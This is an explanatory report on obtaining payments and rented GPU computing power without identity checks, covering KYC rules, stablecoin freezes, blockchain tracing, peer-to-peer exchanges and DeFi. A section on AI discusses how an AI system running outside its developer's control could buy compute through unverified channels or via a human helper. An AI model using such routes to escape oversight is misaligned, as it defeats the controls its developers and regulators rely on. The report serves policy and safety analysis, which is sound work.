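# Payments and computing power obtained without identity checks

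## What an identity check is and who has to make it

In an identity check, a business collects a customer's identity details and checks them against evidence, usually before opening an account. The financial industry calls this "know your customer", or KYC. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to do these checks, and international standards extend the duty to virtual asset service providers (VASPs), the businesses that exchange, transfer or keep cryptocurrency for others. Some cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, also check their customers' identities.

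Money and computing power can change hands without an identity check. A person may keep cryptocurrency in a self-custodied wallet, whose keys nobody else holds, and pay from it directly. Peer-to-peer exchanges match people who want to trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Decentralized finance (DeFi) offers trading and lending through programs on a blockchain, and prepaid cards and vouchers work without a bank account. Some marketplaces rent out GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, for cryptocurrency, and resellers buy computing power from a large provider and sell it to customers who never deal with that provider. Any of these can be an unverified channel, meaning that no party to the sale has checked who the buyer is, although some platforms and sellers of each kind do check.

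### The parts of a check

A full check has four parts. The business collects details, usually a name, an address and a date of birth for a private person. It verifies them against something the customer could not simply make up, such as a passport or an entry in a company register. It screens the name against sanctions lists of people and organizations it may not deal with. Finally, it keeps a record so that an investigator with a court order can later connect the account with a person.

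Most national rules are based on a standard from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body for anti-money-laundering policy. Its Recommendation 10, as *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarizes it, requires financial institutions to verify who their customers are, identify the beneficial owners, and understand the purpose and nature of the business relationship. A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer. If institutions didn't have to identify that person, a shell company could pass the check with its own registration papers. Knowing the purpose of the relationship helps the institution spot behavior that doesn't fit it. For example, a bank that knows an account belongs to a corner shop can tell that moving millions through it is unusual.

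The check is therefore an ongoing program more than a single event. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, cites the US rule for broker-dealers, under which each firm must "establish, document, and maintain" a written customer identification program. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, describes minimum standards for a similar program at cloud companies. The standards cover which documents and procedures establish a customer's identity, which records the provider must keep securely, and how it limits other people's access to those records. The access limits reflect a risk of checking, since a company that verifies its customers also accumulates identity papers worth stealing.

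The parts of an identity check depend on each other. Screening unverified names catches only sanctioned people who give their real names. A verified identity is of little use to the police if the business discards it the next day. The Bureau's proposal gives the example of foreign resellers of US cloud services, which might not track who their customers are, so legal process aimed at finding a hacker may not produce a name.

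### Why the duty falls on intermediaries

The law requires the businesses that handle payments to find out who receives the money, rather than putting that duty on everyone who makes a payment. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes similar duties in other industries. Airlines must verify passengers' identities, keep records on them and refuse boarding in specified cases. Some governments require telecommunications companies to keep data on their customers' activities for a set time.

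These businesses are few compared with their customers, they keep records anyway, and they can refuse service. A regulator can inspect every exchange in its country, but not everyone who pays a friend. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) lists what states must do about VASPs under Recommendation 15, and every item on the list requires a business to regulate. States must license or register VASPs, supervise them, penalize those that operate without a license or break the rules, and apply financial sanctions obligations to them.

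Whether a business must check identities depends on what it does for other people. A company that exchanges, transfers or safeguards cryptocurrency for customers is a VASP. A company that only issues a token is not a VASP unless it also exchanges the token for customers' dollars as a business. The maker of a hardware wallet or wallet software is not a VASP either, as long as it performs none of the covered services. For DeFi, the test under the standards is whether a person has control or "sufficient influence" over the arrangement. FATF accepts that sometimes no such person can be found, in which case there may be no VASP, but it adds that many DeFi arrangements are decentralized in name only.

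According to FATF, direct transfers between self-custodied wallets "are not explicitly subject to AML/CFT controls" (against money laundering and terrorist financing), because the obligations generally fall on intermediaries, not individuals. The main exceptions are targeted financial sanctions, which can also bind individuals. These sanctions prohibit paying certain people but don't create a procedure for identifying the payee.

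Suppose someone buys $500 of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold the value of a dollar, at a licensed exchange. The exchange has a duty to identify its customers, so it checks the buyer's passport. The buyer moves the coins to a self-custodied wallet and pays a programmer abroad, who receives them in another such wallet and spends them on renting a server. Once the coins leave the exchange, no one has a duty to identify anyone, because the buyer and the programmer are private individuals and the server company is a merchant paid for its own service. The travel rule, which makes VASPs pass on the names of a transfer's sender and recipient, does not apply to the last two payments, because neither involves a VASP. Since the law places these duties only on intermediaries, this gap would remain even if every regulated business complied perfectly.

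Computing power differs from payments in that there is nearly always an intermediary, because somebody owns the machines, but that intermediary has had no duty to check customers' identities. FATF's standards cover finance, and a company that rents out servers is not a financial institution, so it collects what it needs for billing and fraud protection. Companies that commented on an earlier stage of the US proposal told the Bureau of Industry and Security that cloud providers don't all ask for the same data, although they normally require an email address and a payment method. Heim and colleagues found that providers hold a good deal more, including billing addresses, network addresses and device identifiers, but that customers can potentially falsify much of it. Providers' records of which hardware a customer rented and for how many hours are much more reliable, because the customer can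 hardly alter them.

### Four meanings of "no identity check"

The phrase "no identity check" covers several situations, and they leave an investigator with very different things to work with.

At one extreme, the seller collects no personal details. For example, a trading program on a blockchain accepts any wallet that sends it a valid instruction, without requiring a name. The only record is the payment trail and perhaps a network address.

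More often the seller takes an email address or a card number and does not verify it. Most customers give true details and are easy to find afterwards, but a customer who wants to stay hidden can give false ones. The card matters more than the email address because, if a bank issued it to an account holder, the bank has checked that person's identity and the seller in effect relies on that check. The seller loses this check when a customer pays in cryptocurrency from a self-custodied wallet, and may also lose it when a customer uses a prepaid card. So the payment methods a cloud company accepts can matter as much as the questions on its sign-up form.

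Rules may also waive a check below a threshold, on the reasoning that small sums do limited harm while a check costs about the same whatever the amount. But small sums add up, which is also a problem for financial reporting rules. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that buy and sell, notes that money services businesses in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and that the law separately prohibits "structuring", the splitting of transactions to stay below the reporting line. Such a ban works only if someone can tell that many small payments come from the same person, which is hard if no one has taken a name.

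Finally, the provider may have properly checked someone other than the user. When a provider verifies a reseller that sells to its own customers, the provider's records contain a real name, but it is the reseller's rather than the customer's. The same problem arises when several people share an account. An investigator at least has someone to question, but what they learn from a reseller depends largely on the records it kept.

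Getting past a check with a stolen passport or a forged document is a different problem from all of these, because somebody had the duty to check, carried it out and was deceived. The remedy is better verification, such as comparing the customer's face with the photograph on the document, but that does nothing for a channel in which nobody looks at documents. A false name on a form that no one verifies belongs with the unverified channels, since there was no check to defeat. Some commenters on the US cloud proposal said that any such rule would be ineffective because malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid identity verification. That is a fair reason to expect less from new checks but a weaker reason to have none, since forging or stealing an identity takes effort and carries risks that a buyer avoids by using an unverified channel.

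### Why the question matters for AI

Researchers in AI safety are interested in these channels because an AI system would need money and computing power to run outside its developer's control. A copy of a model has to run on somebody's machines, and it has to pay to use them unless it breaks in or finds a host willing to lend them. An identity check could stop it at the point of purchase, since an AI system has no passport or legal person of its own to present. Heim and colleagues rated closing a customer's account as highly feasible for cloud companies. They judged that cutting off a particular model for dangerous behavior was not possible at the time without looking into the customer's code or data, which providers by design do not normally do. The account holder's identity is therefore one of the few things a provider can readily act on. However, an AI system with a human helper, willing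 or deceived, can have the helper pass the check.

Existing rules do not settle who the customer is when software holds the wallet. *SoK* points out that they assume a human account holder, and warns that launderers could use chains of agents to hide who really owns the money. Some proposals would extend the check to the software. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent", under which a firm would establish who operates an agent, which legal person is behind it, what it is authorized to spend, and who can pause it or reverse its actions. *How to Count AIs* would require AI agents that take economically significant actions to operate through a registered legal entity, the "A-corp", and would require businesses to verify an agent's credentials before dealing with it. The human principal's name would normally be hidden from the other party but available to investigators. Both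 schemes trace an agent to a person or company, so an agent with nobody behind it would have no valid credentials to show. But this would exclude it only from businesses that check its credentials, and both schemes have the same difficulty as the older rules where no business stands between buyer and seller.

### A yardstick: eight GPUs for a month

Eight H100-class GPUs rented for one month is a useful unit for comparing sums of money with amounts of computing power. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and a standard server of this type holds eight. A month has about 730 hours, so the rental comes to 8 × 730 = 5,840 GPU-hours.

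EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported two prices for mid-October 2026. An index of transactions at "neoclouds", the newer cloud companies that specialize in GPUs, was $2.74 per GPU-hour. The median advertised rate, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. The month costs about $16,000 at the transaction price and about $20,600 at the advertised price, and a newcomer with no negotiated contract may well pay closer to the advertised price. This report uses the lower figure as its yardstick.

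The price has changed a lot. An index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $6.62 per GPU-hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. At the 2023 price, the same month of eight GPUs would have cost nearly $39,000. Money was not always enough to get the chips, since SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. CME Group (2026), the derivatives exchange, announced a futures contract for one month's rent of one H100, which it plans to launch in October 2026, pending regulatory review. Eight of these contracts would match the yardstick.

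The yardstick of eight H100s is roughly what it takes to run one copy of a large existing model. With 80 gigabytes of memory each, the chips have 640 gigabytes in total. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 400 gigabytes, which leaves 240 gigabytes for its working data. Training a frontier model requires data centers with tens of thousands of such chips and budgets that Heim and colleagues put at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

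## Self-custodied wallets and stablecoins

A self-custodied wallet consists of a cryptographic key and the software for using it. The coins exist only as entries in a ledger, the blockchain. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of this ledger, and whoever has the key can change the entries that belong to it. To see where the payer might have to give a name, suppose someone rents eight GPUs for a month and pays the $16,000 in a stablecoin on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains.

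### A payment step by step

The wallet software first generates a private key, which is a random number between 1 and roughly 2^256 (78 digits long). Any computer can do this, even offline, and a program can do it as easily as a person. Nobody issues keys or keeps a register of them, and the range is so large that two wallets will practically never generate the same key.

The software computes a public key K from the private key k by adding together k copies of a fixed point G on an elliptic curve, so K = kG. This takes a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method recovers k from K in a feasible time. The software then runs the public key through a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and keeps the last 20 bytes as the address. The customer can give this address to anyone who wants to send them coins, much like a bank account number, but can get one without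 a bank opening a file on them.

A new self-custodied wallet is empty, and its first coins have to come from an exchange or from somebody else's wallet. If they come from a licensed exchange, the exchange knows which customer requested the withdrawal and which address received the coins.

To pay for the GPUs, the software writes a short message with the recipient's address, the amount, a fee and a serial number, and signs it with the private key. Only the holder of the key can produce a valid signature for this message, and anyone can verify it without learning the key. The serial number prevents the same signed message from being used twice. Computers on the network check the signature, the serial number and the balance. One of them puts the payment into the next block of the ledger, and the others check that block and add it to their own copies. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds,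 and the payment is practically irreversible after about 15 minutes.

None of these steps requires a name. The network's computers check only whether the signature fits the address, so a thief with a copied key can pay as easily as the owner. But the ledger records both addresses, the amount and the time, and anyone can read it for as long as the blockchain exists. Payments are therefore pseudonymous, with everything a holder does under an address linked to that address. A few cryptocurrencies hide addresses or amounts, but the large stablecoins run on open ledgers. According to FATF, criminals often create new addresses and abandon old ones, which makes it harder to tell whether a given payment is connected to them. However, transfers between the old and new addresses also appear on the ledger, and investigators can use them to link the addresses.

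### Why stablecoins matter more than bitcoin

Bitcoin has allowed payments without identity checks since 2009. It is awkward for paying bills in dollars, because a GPU company that accepts bitcoin risks a fall in its price before the company can sell it. The issuer of a typical stablecoin holds dollars or government bonds and promises to redeem each coin for one dollar, so the seller can set prices in the coin and keep the coins it receives.

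The first coin promoted as worth exactly one dollar appeared in 2014. FATF counted 259 stablecoins in circulation at the end of June 2025 and put their total value at $316 billion in October of that year, about 8% of the value of all cryptocurrencies. Coins backed by ordinary currency made up 95% of that value, and dollar-backed coins made up 97% of that share, or about $291 billion. About 90% of stablecoins were centralized, meaning that a company or other body runs them.

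Stablecoins are also easy to sell. Their 24-hour trading volume was $156 billion in October 2025, compared with $55 billion for bitcoin. A holder who needs another currency can usually find a buyer quickly without moving the price.

The evidence on the use of stablecoins as payment is weaker. FATF reports that North Korean organizations have used USDT, Tether's stablecoin, in deals for military equipment and for copper used in munitions. Unlicensed brokers who turn cryptocurrency into cash typically ask for stablecoins. So some sellers accept stablecoins as final payment, even for large and illegal purchases. It is less clear how common this is among ordinary businesses. The European Systemic Risk Board has questioned how much of the stablecoin volume is payment, and attributes the market's size to people trading other cryptocurrencies. FATF also describes the data on purchases of goods and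 services as limited. However, some server companies accept stablecoins, which is enough for someone who wants to rent servers.

### Whom the issuer identifies

A stablecoin issuer sells new coins directly to its primary customers, usually exchanges and institutions, and lets them return coins for dollars. It checks these customers' identities as a bank would. The primary customers then sell the coins to other people, the secondary holders. A secondary holder may keep coins at an exchange, which knows its customers, or in a self-custodied wallet, in which case perhaps nobody has checked who the holder is. In the GPU example, the issuer knows the exchange that bought the coins, and the exchange knows the customer who withdrew them. If that customer sold them privately to the person renting the GPUs, neither company knows who the renter is.

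Issuers usually redeem coins only for primary customers, so an identity check at redemption can miss secondary holders, who can sell their coins to an exchange or another person for ordinary money, or simply spend them. FATF's report describes a German case in which a company applied for a license to issue euro tokens to businesses, which would pass them on to their own customers. Because the issuer would not see who finally held the tokens, the license conditions included closer scrutiny of the business clients. The issuer must also verify the owner of a self-custodied wallet before any redemption to that wallet. Someone who spends the tokens without redeeming them would not face this check.

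An issuer could instead admit only wallets whose owners have been identified. A Swiss financial institution plans a stablecoin in Swiss francs that works this way. The coin's program will contain an allow-list and reject any transfer unless both addresses are on it. Self-custodied wallets can be added to the list once a Swiss bank, a VASP or a comparably regulated foreign bank has verified the owner, who would still hold the only key. FATF objects that an allow-list may drive people who value their privacy out of stablecoins altogether. Issuers more often use a deny-list, which lets every address transact except the ones they have blocked.

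### How a freeze works

A stablecoin is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that keeps a table of addresses and balances. When someone sends coins, the program subtracts the amount from the sender's balance and adds it to the recipient's. It can first check the address against a deny-list that only the issuer can edit. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) describes such a list in both USDT and USDC, the coin of the American company Circle. The issuer adds an address with a single transaction. The holder can still sign payments with their key, but the program rejects them.

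Freezing an address has a narrower effect than closing a bank account. An address on Tether's list can no longer send USDT but can still receive it, according to *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021), a comparison of conventional and decentralized finance. Any bitcoin or ether under the same key stays usable. But the issuer can also destroy the frozen coins and issue new ones, for instance to carry out a confiscation order. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, reports that Tether destroyed more than half of all frozen USDT in 2025, and that only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have ever come off the list. The low removal rate could mean that Tether makes few mistakes or that appeals rarely succeed. Mistakes are possible because, as Daodu points out, an innocent person may receive stolen coins in a private trade.

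An issuer can freeze the coins at an address without knowing the owner's name. Freezing therefore works on self-custodied wallets that no one has ever linked to a person, whereas none of the identity rules do.

Issuers now freeze addresses far more than they did a few years ago. *CeFi vs. DeFi* found 449 addresses on Tether's Ethereum blocklist in 2021 and eight on Circle's. EMM Legal counts 4,858 addresses that Tether added within twelve months, holding more than $2.24 billion. In January 2026, Tether blocked $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze up to then, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026).

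Sources differ on the total value of frozen stablecoins. Tether said in April 2026 that it had frozen more than $4.4 billion in over 2,300 cases with law enforcement agencies. ForkLog reports that the analytics firm Elliptic counted about $2.5 billion frozen in 5,700 wallets across all issuers at the end of 2025. New freezes in early 2026 explain part of the difference, and the two companies may count different things. The higher figure is only about 1.4% of the value of all stablecoins in October 2025.

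Stablecoin issuers can freeze stolen funds quickly, as they did after the theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on October 29, 2026. Thieves took about $6.36 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which follows a timeline by the analytics firm TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep of the wallets, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. By half past midnight, TRM counted $2.7 billion frozen, or 42% of the loss. Binance later put the figure at about $3 billion, according to Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026).

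After the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the comparable share was about 3%. Novaknown attributes the difference to the assets stolen, which were nearly all ether at Bybit and largely stablecoins at Binance. Two cases are too few to rule out that issuers had also become quicker to freeze funds, but no issuer could have frozen the ether stolen from Bybit.

Binance's loss was also highly visible, because the company raised the alarm at once and several analytics firms were watching the wallets. Issuers typically block an address after police contact them or after it appears on a sanctions list, so FATF calls the deny-list the more reactive approach. A $16,000 payment to a server company gives nobody a reason to request a freeze unless someone has reported the coins stolen or already suspects the wallet. Freezing can therefore help stop known criminals, but it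 does little to identify an unremarkable buyer.

### Coins beyond the issuer's reach

Someone who expects a freeze can hold a currency that has no issuer, such as ether or bitcoin. After the freezes, the Binance thieves still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion. Novaknown reports that they sold about $325 million in USDT for ether worth about $285 million, a loss of about 12% to hold coins that no company could block. They sold this huge sum within hours, so an ordinary holder who swaps a few thousand dollars would lose a much smaller percentage.

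A coin with no issuer can sometimes still be seized. Some of the stolen ether was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency powers to take 8,426 ether out of the attacker's wallet without the attacker's signature. Ethereum itself and Bitcoin have no such council.

Some stablecoins, like ether and bitcoin, have no freeze function, but they also offer the steady value that ether and bitcoin lack. FATF names DAI, one of a group of stablecoins backed by other cryptocurrencies. A program often handles issuance, collateral and redemption for these coins, and some designs let users create coins by depositing collateral. After Tether froze addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in mid-2025, FATF warned that sanctioned Iranian organizations might move to coins like DAI, though this shift has not yet been observed.

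Coins backed by cryptocurrency account for about 3% of stablecoin activity. If their share of the market's value is similar, they are worth about $9.5 billion. This is small for a state that wants to move its oil revenue, but it is enough to rent eight GPUs for a month nearly 600,000 times. The size of the market therefore hardly limits a buyer of computing power, who only needs a seller that accepts the coin or a way to swap it for one the seller accepts.

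Wrapping a stablecoin also weakens its issuer's power to freeze it. To use a stablecoin on a blockchain where its issuer does not operate, a holder can deposit it with a bridge, a service that locks up the original and issues a copy, called a wrapped coin, on the other chain. The issuer's deny-list is part of the original's program, and the copy runs on a separate program. The issuer can still freeze the originals in the bridge, but it cannot single out one holder on the other chain, so a freeze would affect everyone who holds a copy, including people who have done nothing wrong. The people who run the bridge can sometimes step in, depending on how the bridge works. During an attack on the trading platform Balancer in November 2025, the board that governs the Gnosis bridge temporarily halted outflows of USDC and several other tokens, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*.

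An organization with enough customers can also launch its own stablecoin. In July 2024 Tether froze about $29 million in a wallet linked to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that the US Treasury has since cut off from the American financial system over money laundering. In September 2024 Huione launched USDH, a dollar stablecoin it advertised as safe from freezes. The freeze cost the group money and also gave it a reason to stop using coins that others could freeze.

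USDH is a weaker substitute for USDT than DAI is. Its value depends on Huione's willingness and ability to pay, and governments can act against Huione's staff, bank accounts and offices. Merchants who already did business on Huione's platforms had reason to accept USDH. A server company abroad has much less reason to, so a holder would first have to exchange USDH for a better-known coin, and would then be under the control of that coin's issuer again.

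### What tracing can find

Stablecoin companies answer concerns about anonymity by pointing to the public record of transactions. Tether argues that public blockchains, unlike cash, give investigators a visible trail. This is true but incomplete. Banknotes leave no record of who held them, while an investigator with one blockchain address can list every payment to and from it, years later and without a court order. If the owner of the address is careless once, for example by sending coins from it to an exchange account in their own name, the earlier payments can be linked to them as well.

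Comparing stablecoins with cash favors Tether, but nobody can pay a server company on another continent with banknotes over the internet. Customers usually pay by bank transfer or card, which leaves a trail with customer records at both ends. A stablecoin payment between self-custodied wallets is more visible to the public than a bank transfer but gives investigators less information about the people involved.

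Investigators can sometimes identify a group by tracing alone. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reported that within a day of the Binance theft, TRM Labs and the analytics firm Chainalysis both attributed it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit. North Korea denied any involvement. Chainalysis had seen the stolen funds mix with the proceeds of an earlier theft. This method works only when investigators already know something about the other money.

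Identifying the thieves does not recover the money either. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) named the same unit within a week of the Bybit theft, but the thieves had already spread the assets over thousands of addresses. FATF later put the number at more than 125,000 wallets on Ethereum alone, and investigators eventually lost track of over $1 billion. In the Binance case, Elliptic had traced about $175 million into some 2,300 bitcoin by November 7, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Elliptic could see where the bitcoin was, but bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it.

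Tracing payments usually identifies an individual only when the trail reaches a business that has the person's name. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) examined an address at Binance that the US Treasury had attributed to a money launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel. Nearly all its funding, more than $700,000, had come from accounts at Coinbase, an American exchange. Because the money moved between two exchanges, the police know which companies to ask for the account holders' names.

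FATF describes a case from India that shows how much an exchange can add to the information in the ledger. The ledger contained the transfers, and the exchange supplied the names, phone numbers and network addresses. The exchange noticed customers who only received USDT, sold it at once and withdrew rupees, while their network addresses pointed to Southeast Asia. Its staff reached 21 of them. These contacts, together with location data, showed that Indians working in scam centers, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were sending their wages home this way. Six of the exchange's users were on a list of travelers who had never returned.

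A payment between two self-custodied wallets involves no such business, so nobody has a duty to report it if it is suspicious. Investigators can set an alert on an address and wait for its coins to reach an exchange, or search the internet for places where the owner has posted the address. An exchange can see coins move to a customer's own wallet, but it sees less and less as they pass through further wallets. The ledger also omits some payments. When two customers of the same exchange pay each other, the exchange normally records the payment only in its internal books. If the exchange is unlicensed and keeps no customer records, investigators may be unable to trace the coins any further.

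In the GPU example, an investigator can trace the $16,000 forward to the rental company, which knows the customer's name only if it asked for one and checked it. The investigator can also trace the money back through one or more wallets to a withdrawal from an exchange, which can name the person who made it. That person may be the renter, or may have sold the coins to a stranger months earlier.

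## Peer-to-peer exchanges, decentralized finance and offshore platforms

The stranger who bought those coins first had to turn dollars into cryptocurrency, and a server company paid in stablecoins may later have to turn them back into dollars to pay its staff. The industry calls these conversions the on-ramp and the off-ramp. Licensed exchanges offer both and check their customers' identities. Peer-to-peer exchanges and offshore platforms also offer both, sometimes with weak checks or none. Decentralized finance (DeFi) programs only swap one coin for another, but most do so for anyone with a wallet.

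### Peer-to-peer exchanges

Suppose the person renting the GPUs has $16,000 in a bank account and finds a seller on a peer-to-peer exchange who has posted a price and a list of accepted payment methods. When the buyer accepts the offer, the platform locks the seller's 16,000 USDT in escrow so that the seller cannot withdraw them or sell them to someone else. The buyer then sends the dollars by bank transfer directly to the seller. Once the seller confirms that the money has arrived, the platform releases the coins to the buyer's wallet. If the seller denies receiving the money, a moderator asks both sides for evidence, such as bank statements, and decides who gets the coins.

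The platform never handles the dollars, but it often holds the coins during the trade. Some platforms instead lock the coins at an address with three keys, one each for the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator. Any two keys can release the coins, so the buyer and seller can complete a normal trade by themselves, and no one can take the coins alone. Custody of the coins affects who must check identities. A platform that keeps coins for its users as a business is a VASP, while a website that only lists offers generally is not. A platform with three-key escrow falls between the two, although FATF also counts a business that "actively facilitates" an exchange as a VASP.

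The trade leaves two records. The blockchain shows a transfer of 16,000 USDT to the buyer's address, but no name. The banks have both people's names, the amount and the time, but they see only a payment between two private individuals. An investigator who gets the platform's trade log can connect the two records. Without the log, the investigator can only look for a transfer of coins worth about the same amount soon after the bank payment, and on a busy day there may be many. If the seller used a borrowed bank account, the bank's records lead first to the account holder. Cash handed over in person leaves no bank record of the payment.

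Governments have brought the large platforms under control mainly by treating them as financial businesses. LocalBitcoins, a Finnish company that was once the best known of them, ended in-person cash trades and began verifying its users in 2019, when Finland started to regulate such companies. It closed in 2023. Its American competitor Paxful let customers trade without adequate checks until 2019, and one of its founders pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to run it without an effective anti-money-laundering program. Paxful shut down in November 2025, and a month later the company itself agreed to plead guilty. It paid $4 million because it could not afford the $112.5 million that prosecutors considered appropriate. Binance, which runs one of the largest peer-to-peer markets, has required all its customers to verify their identities since 2021.

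An individual trader can have the same duties as a platform. In the United States, a person who buys and sells cryptocurrency as a business is a money transmitter, even without employees. In 2019 the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, FinCEN, fined a Californian named Eric Powers about $35,000 for trading bitcoin without registering. Powers had made more than 200 cash trades of over $10,000 each and reported none. Someone who sells a few coins to a friend has no such duties, but it is hard to tell from a chat group advertisement whether the seller trades once a year or every day.

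### Brokers and cash machines

An over-the-counter (OTC) broker trades directly with customers at an agreed price, often in amounts that would move the price on an exchange. These trades usually have no escrow, so whoever pays first has to trust the other side. Licensed brokers identify their customers much as exchanges do. Unlicensed brokers are a common last step in money laundering, according to FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026). Professional launderers move coins through many wallets and swaps, sell them to such a broker or on a poorly controlled exchange, and return the proceeds to their clients through underground banking. In that system, a broker can take coins in one country while a partner pays out cash in another, without a bank transfer between them.

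A cryptocurrency ATM takes banknotes and sends coins to an address that the customer scans. The operator sells from its own stock, so nobody holds the customer's money for long. The United States had about 30,000 of these machines in 2025. Operators must register with FinCEN and run an anti-money-laundering program. Many have asked for only a phone number for small purchases and an identity document for larger ones. The machine's camera may also have recorded the customer's face.

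State laws have made the machines less useful for larger sums. Since 2024, California has limited each customer to $1,000 a day with any one operator, and it now caps the fee at 15% for all but the smallest purchases. At that rate, the fee on enough coins for the month of GPUs would be $2,400. More than a dozen other states had passed laws on the machines by the end of 2025, mainly to protect people from scammers who tell them to deposit their savings there. The FBI put Americans' losses from such scams at about $247 million in 2024 and more than $333 million in the first eleven months of 2025.

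### How a liquidity pool swaps coins

In DeFi, a customer can swap coins without finding someone who wants the opposite trade. The customer trades with a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds a stock of two coins deposited by other users, who share the trading fees. The customer sends in one coin, and the contract pays out the other in the same transaction. If any part of the transaction fails, all of it does, and the customer keeps the original coins but still pays the network fee. The swap needs no escrow because no one has to hold the customer's money while the other side pays.

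Many pools set the price with the rule x·y = k, where x and y are the amounts of the two coins in the pool and k is a constant. Leaving the fee aside, every swap must keep the product the same. If a customer pays in Δx of the first coin and receives Δy of the second, then

(x + Δx)(y − Δy) = x·y, and therefore Δx = x·Δy / (y − Δy).

Suppose the renter holds ether at a market price of $2,500, and the GPU company wants 16,000 USDC. The pool contains 1,000 ether and 2,500,000 USDC, so k is 2.5 billion. The swap leaves 2,484,000 USDC in the pool, which must then contain 2,500,000,000 / 2,484,000 = 1,006.44 ether. The renter therefore pays 6.44 ether, worth about $16,103. With a typical fee of 0.3%, the renter pays 6.46 ether, or about $16,152.

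The swap makes ether slightly cheaper in this pool than elsewhere, at about $2,468. Other traders then buy ether from the pool until its price matches the market again, without anyone having to set it. Larger swaps cost proportionally more. Taking 160,000 USDC out of the same pool would cost about 6.8% more than the market price, even before the fee. This probably explains part of the 12% that the Binance thieves lost when they hurriedly swapped $325 million.

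The program does not require a name, but most people use it through a front end, a website or app that prepares the transaction for their wallet to sign. The company that runs the front end can log network addresses and block particular wallets from using it. But people and other programs can send instructions directly to the pool without the front end.

A swap changes which coin a person holds, but it cannot turn the coin into ordinary money. The program that carries out the swap can only change entries on a blockchain, and a bank balance is an entry in the bank's own books. Someone who wants dollars in a bank account still needs an exchange, a broker or a private buyer, and may have to give their name.

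Regulators rely on this last step to identify people who use DeFi. FATF warns that the safeguard may weaken as payment systems change and people no longer need to convert their coins to ordinary money. A renter whose server company accepts stablecoins already has no need to do so, because they can swap their coins for the right stablecoin and pay with it directly.

### Who controls a DeFi service

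A duty to check identities needs someone to carry it. FATF therefore looks at the whole "DeFi arrangement", meaning the program together with the people and organizations that keep it going. In July 2026 it divided these arrangements into three classes:

- **Centralized:** authorities can identify the people who control the arrangement. The standards apply, and countries should license or register it.
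- **Centralized, with controllers who cannot readily be identified:** somebody has control but hides behind a pseudonym, for example. The standards still apply, but if supervisors cannot find the controllers, FATF advises them to fall back on the measures for arrangements that nobody controls.
- **Truly decentralized:** nobody has control or sufficient influence, and the standards do not apply.

The test is who has "control or sufficient influence", which FATF explains as the ability to make key decisions. A controller may be anyone who can in practice determine or materially influence how the service runs, or who gains significant economic benefit from it. Merely owning a token that rises in price does not make someone a controller.

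FATF lists a dozen signs of control. Some are visible on the blockchain, such as which addresses can replace the program's code, set its fees or choose its source of price data, and which receive the profits. Others are ordinary business facts, such as who runs the website, employs the main developers or owns the brand. No single sign is decisive. An emergency stop that users know about may exist purely for safety, but a secret way into the program often indicates control.

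Voting can hide who controls a service. Many services belong in name to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), in which people who hold governance tokens vote on changes. FATF gives the example of a service where fewer than 1% of wallets hold a majority of the votes. One person can also spread tokens over many wallets, so counting wallets may make power look more widely shared than it is.

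In the American case of Ooki DAO, a company called bZeroX handed control of its trading software to a DAO, and its founders told users that this would help them avoid the law on commodity trading. The founders kept tokens that let them propose changes and vote on them. In June 2023 a federal judge held that the DAO was a "person" under that law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. Because the DAO never appeared in court to argue its side, the ruling carries little weight as a precedent.

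Few countries have applied the test. Of the 142 jurisdictions in FATF's 2026 survey, 132 had not identified any qualifying arrangement on their territory, and only 26 had assessed the risks of DeFi. Four required DeFi arrangements to be licensed or registered, and two had licensed or registered one. FATF (2026) also reports that 44 jurisdictions regard their measures against financial crime as covering DeFi, but most of these have never licensed or registered a DeFi arrangement.

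The figure of 132 probably overstates the failure. When it announced the report, FATF (2026) described these jurisdictions as not having implemented its standards for DeFi, but some may have nothing to license, since North America and Europe account for about 60% of DeFi activity and the 12 largest programs hold over 60% of the money deposited. Only two countries have licensed anything, which is stronger evidence of a gap because FATF believes that many services called decentralized have controllers. FATF cannot license anyone itself and its standards are not law, but PYMNTS's *FATF Warns 'DeFi' Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* notes that more than 200 jurisdictions use them as a benchmark, and that FATF can put a country with lasting deficiencies on its "grey list".

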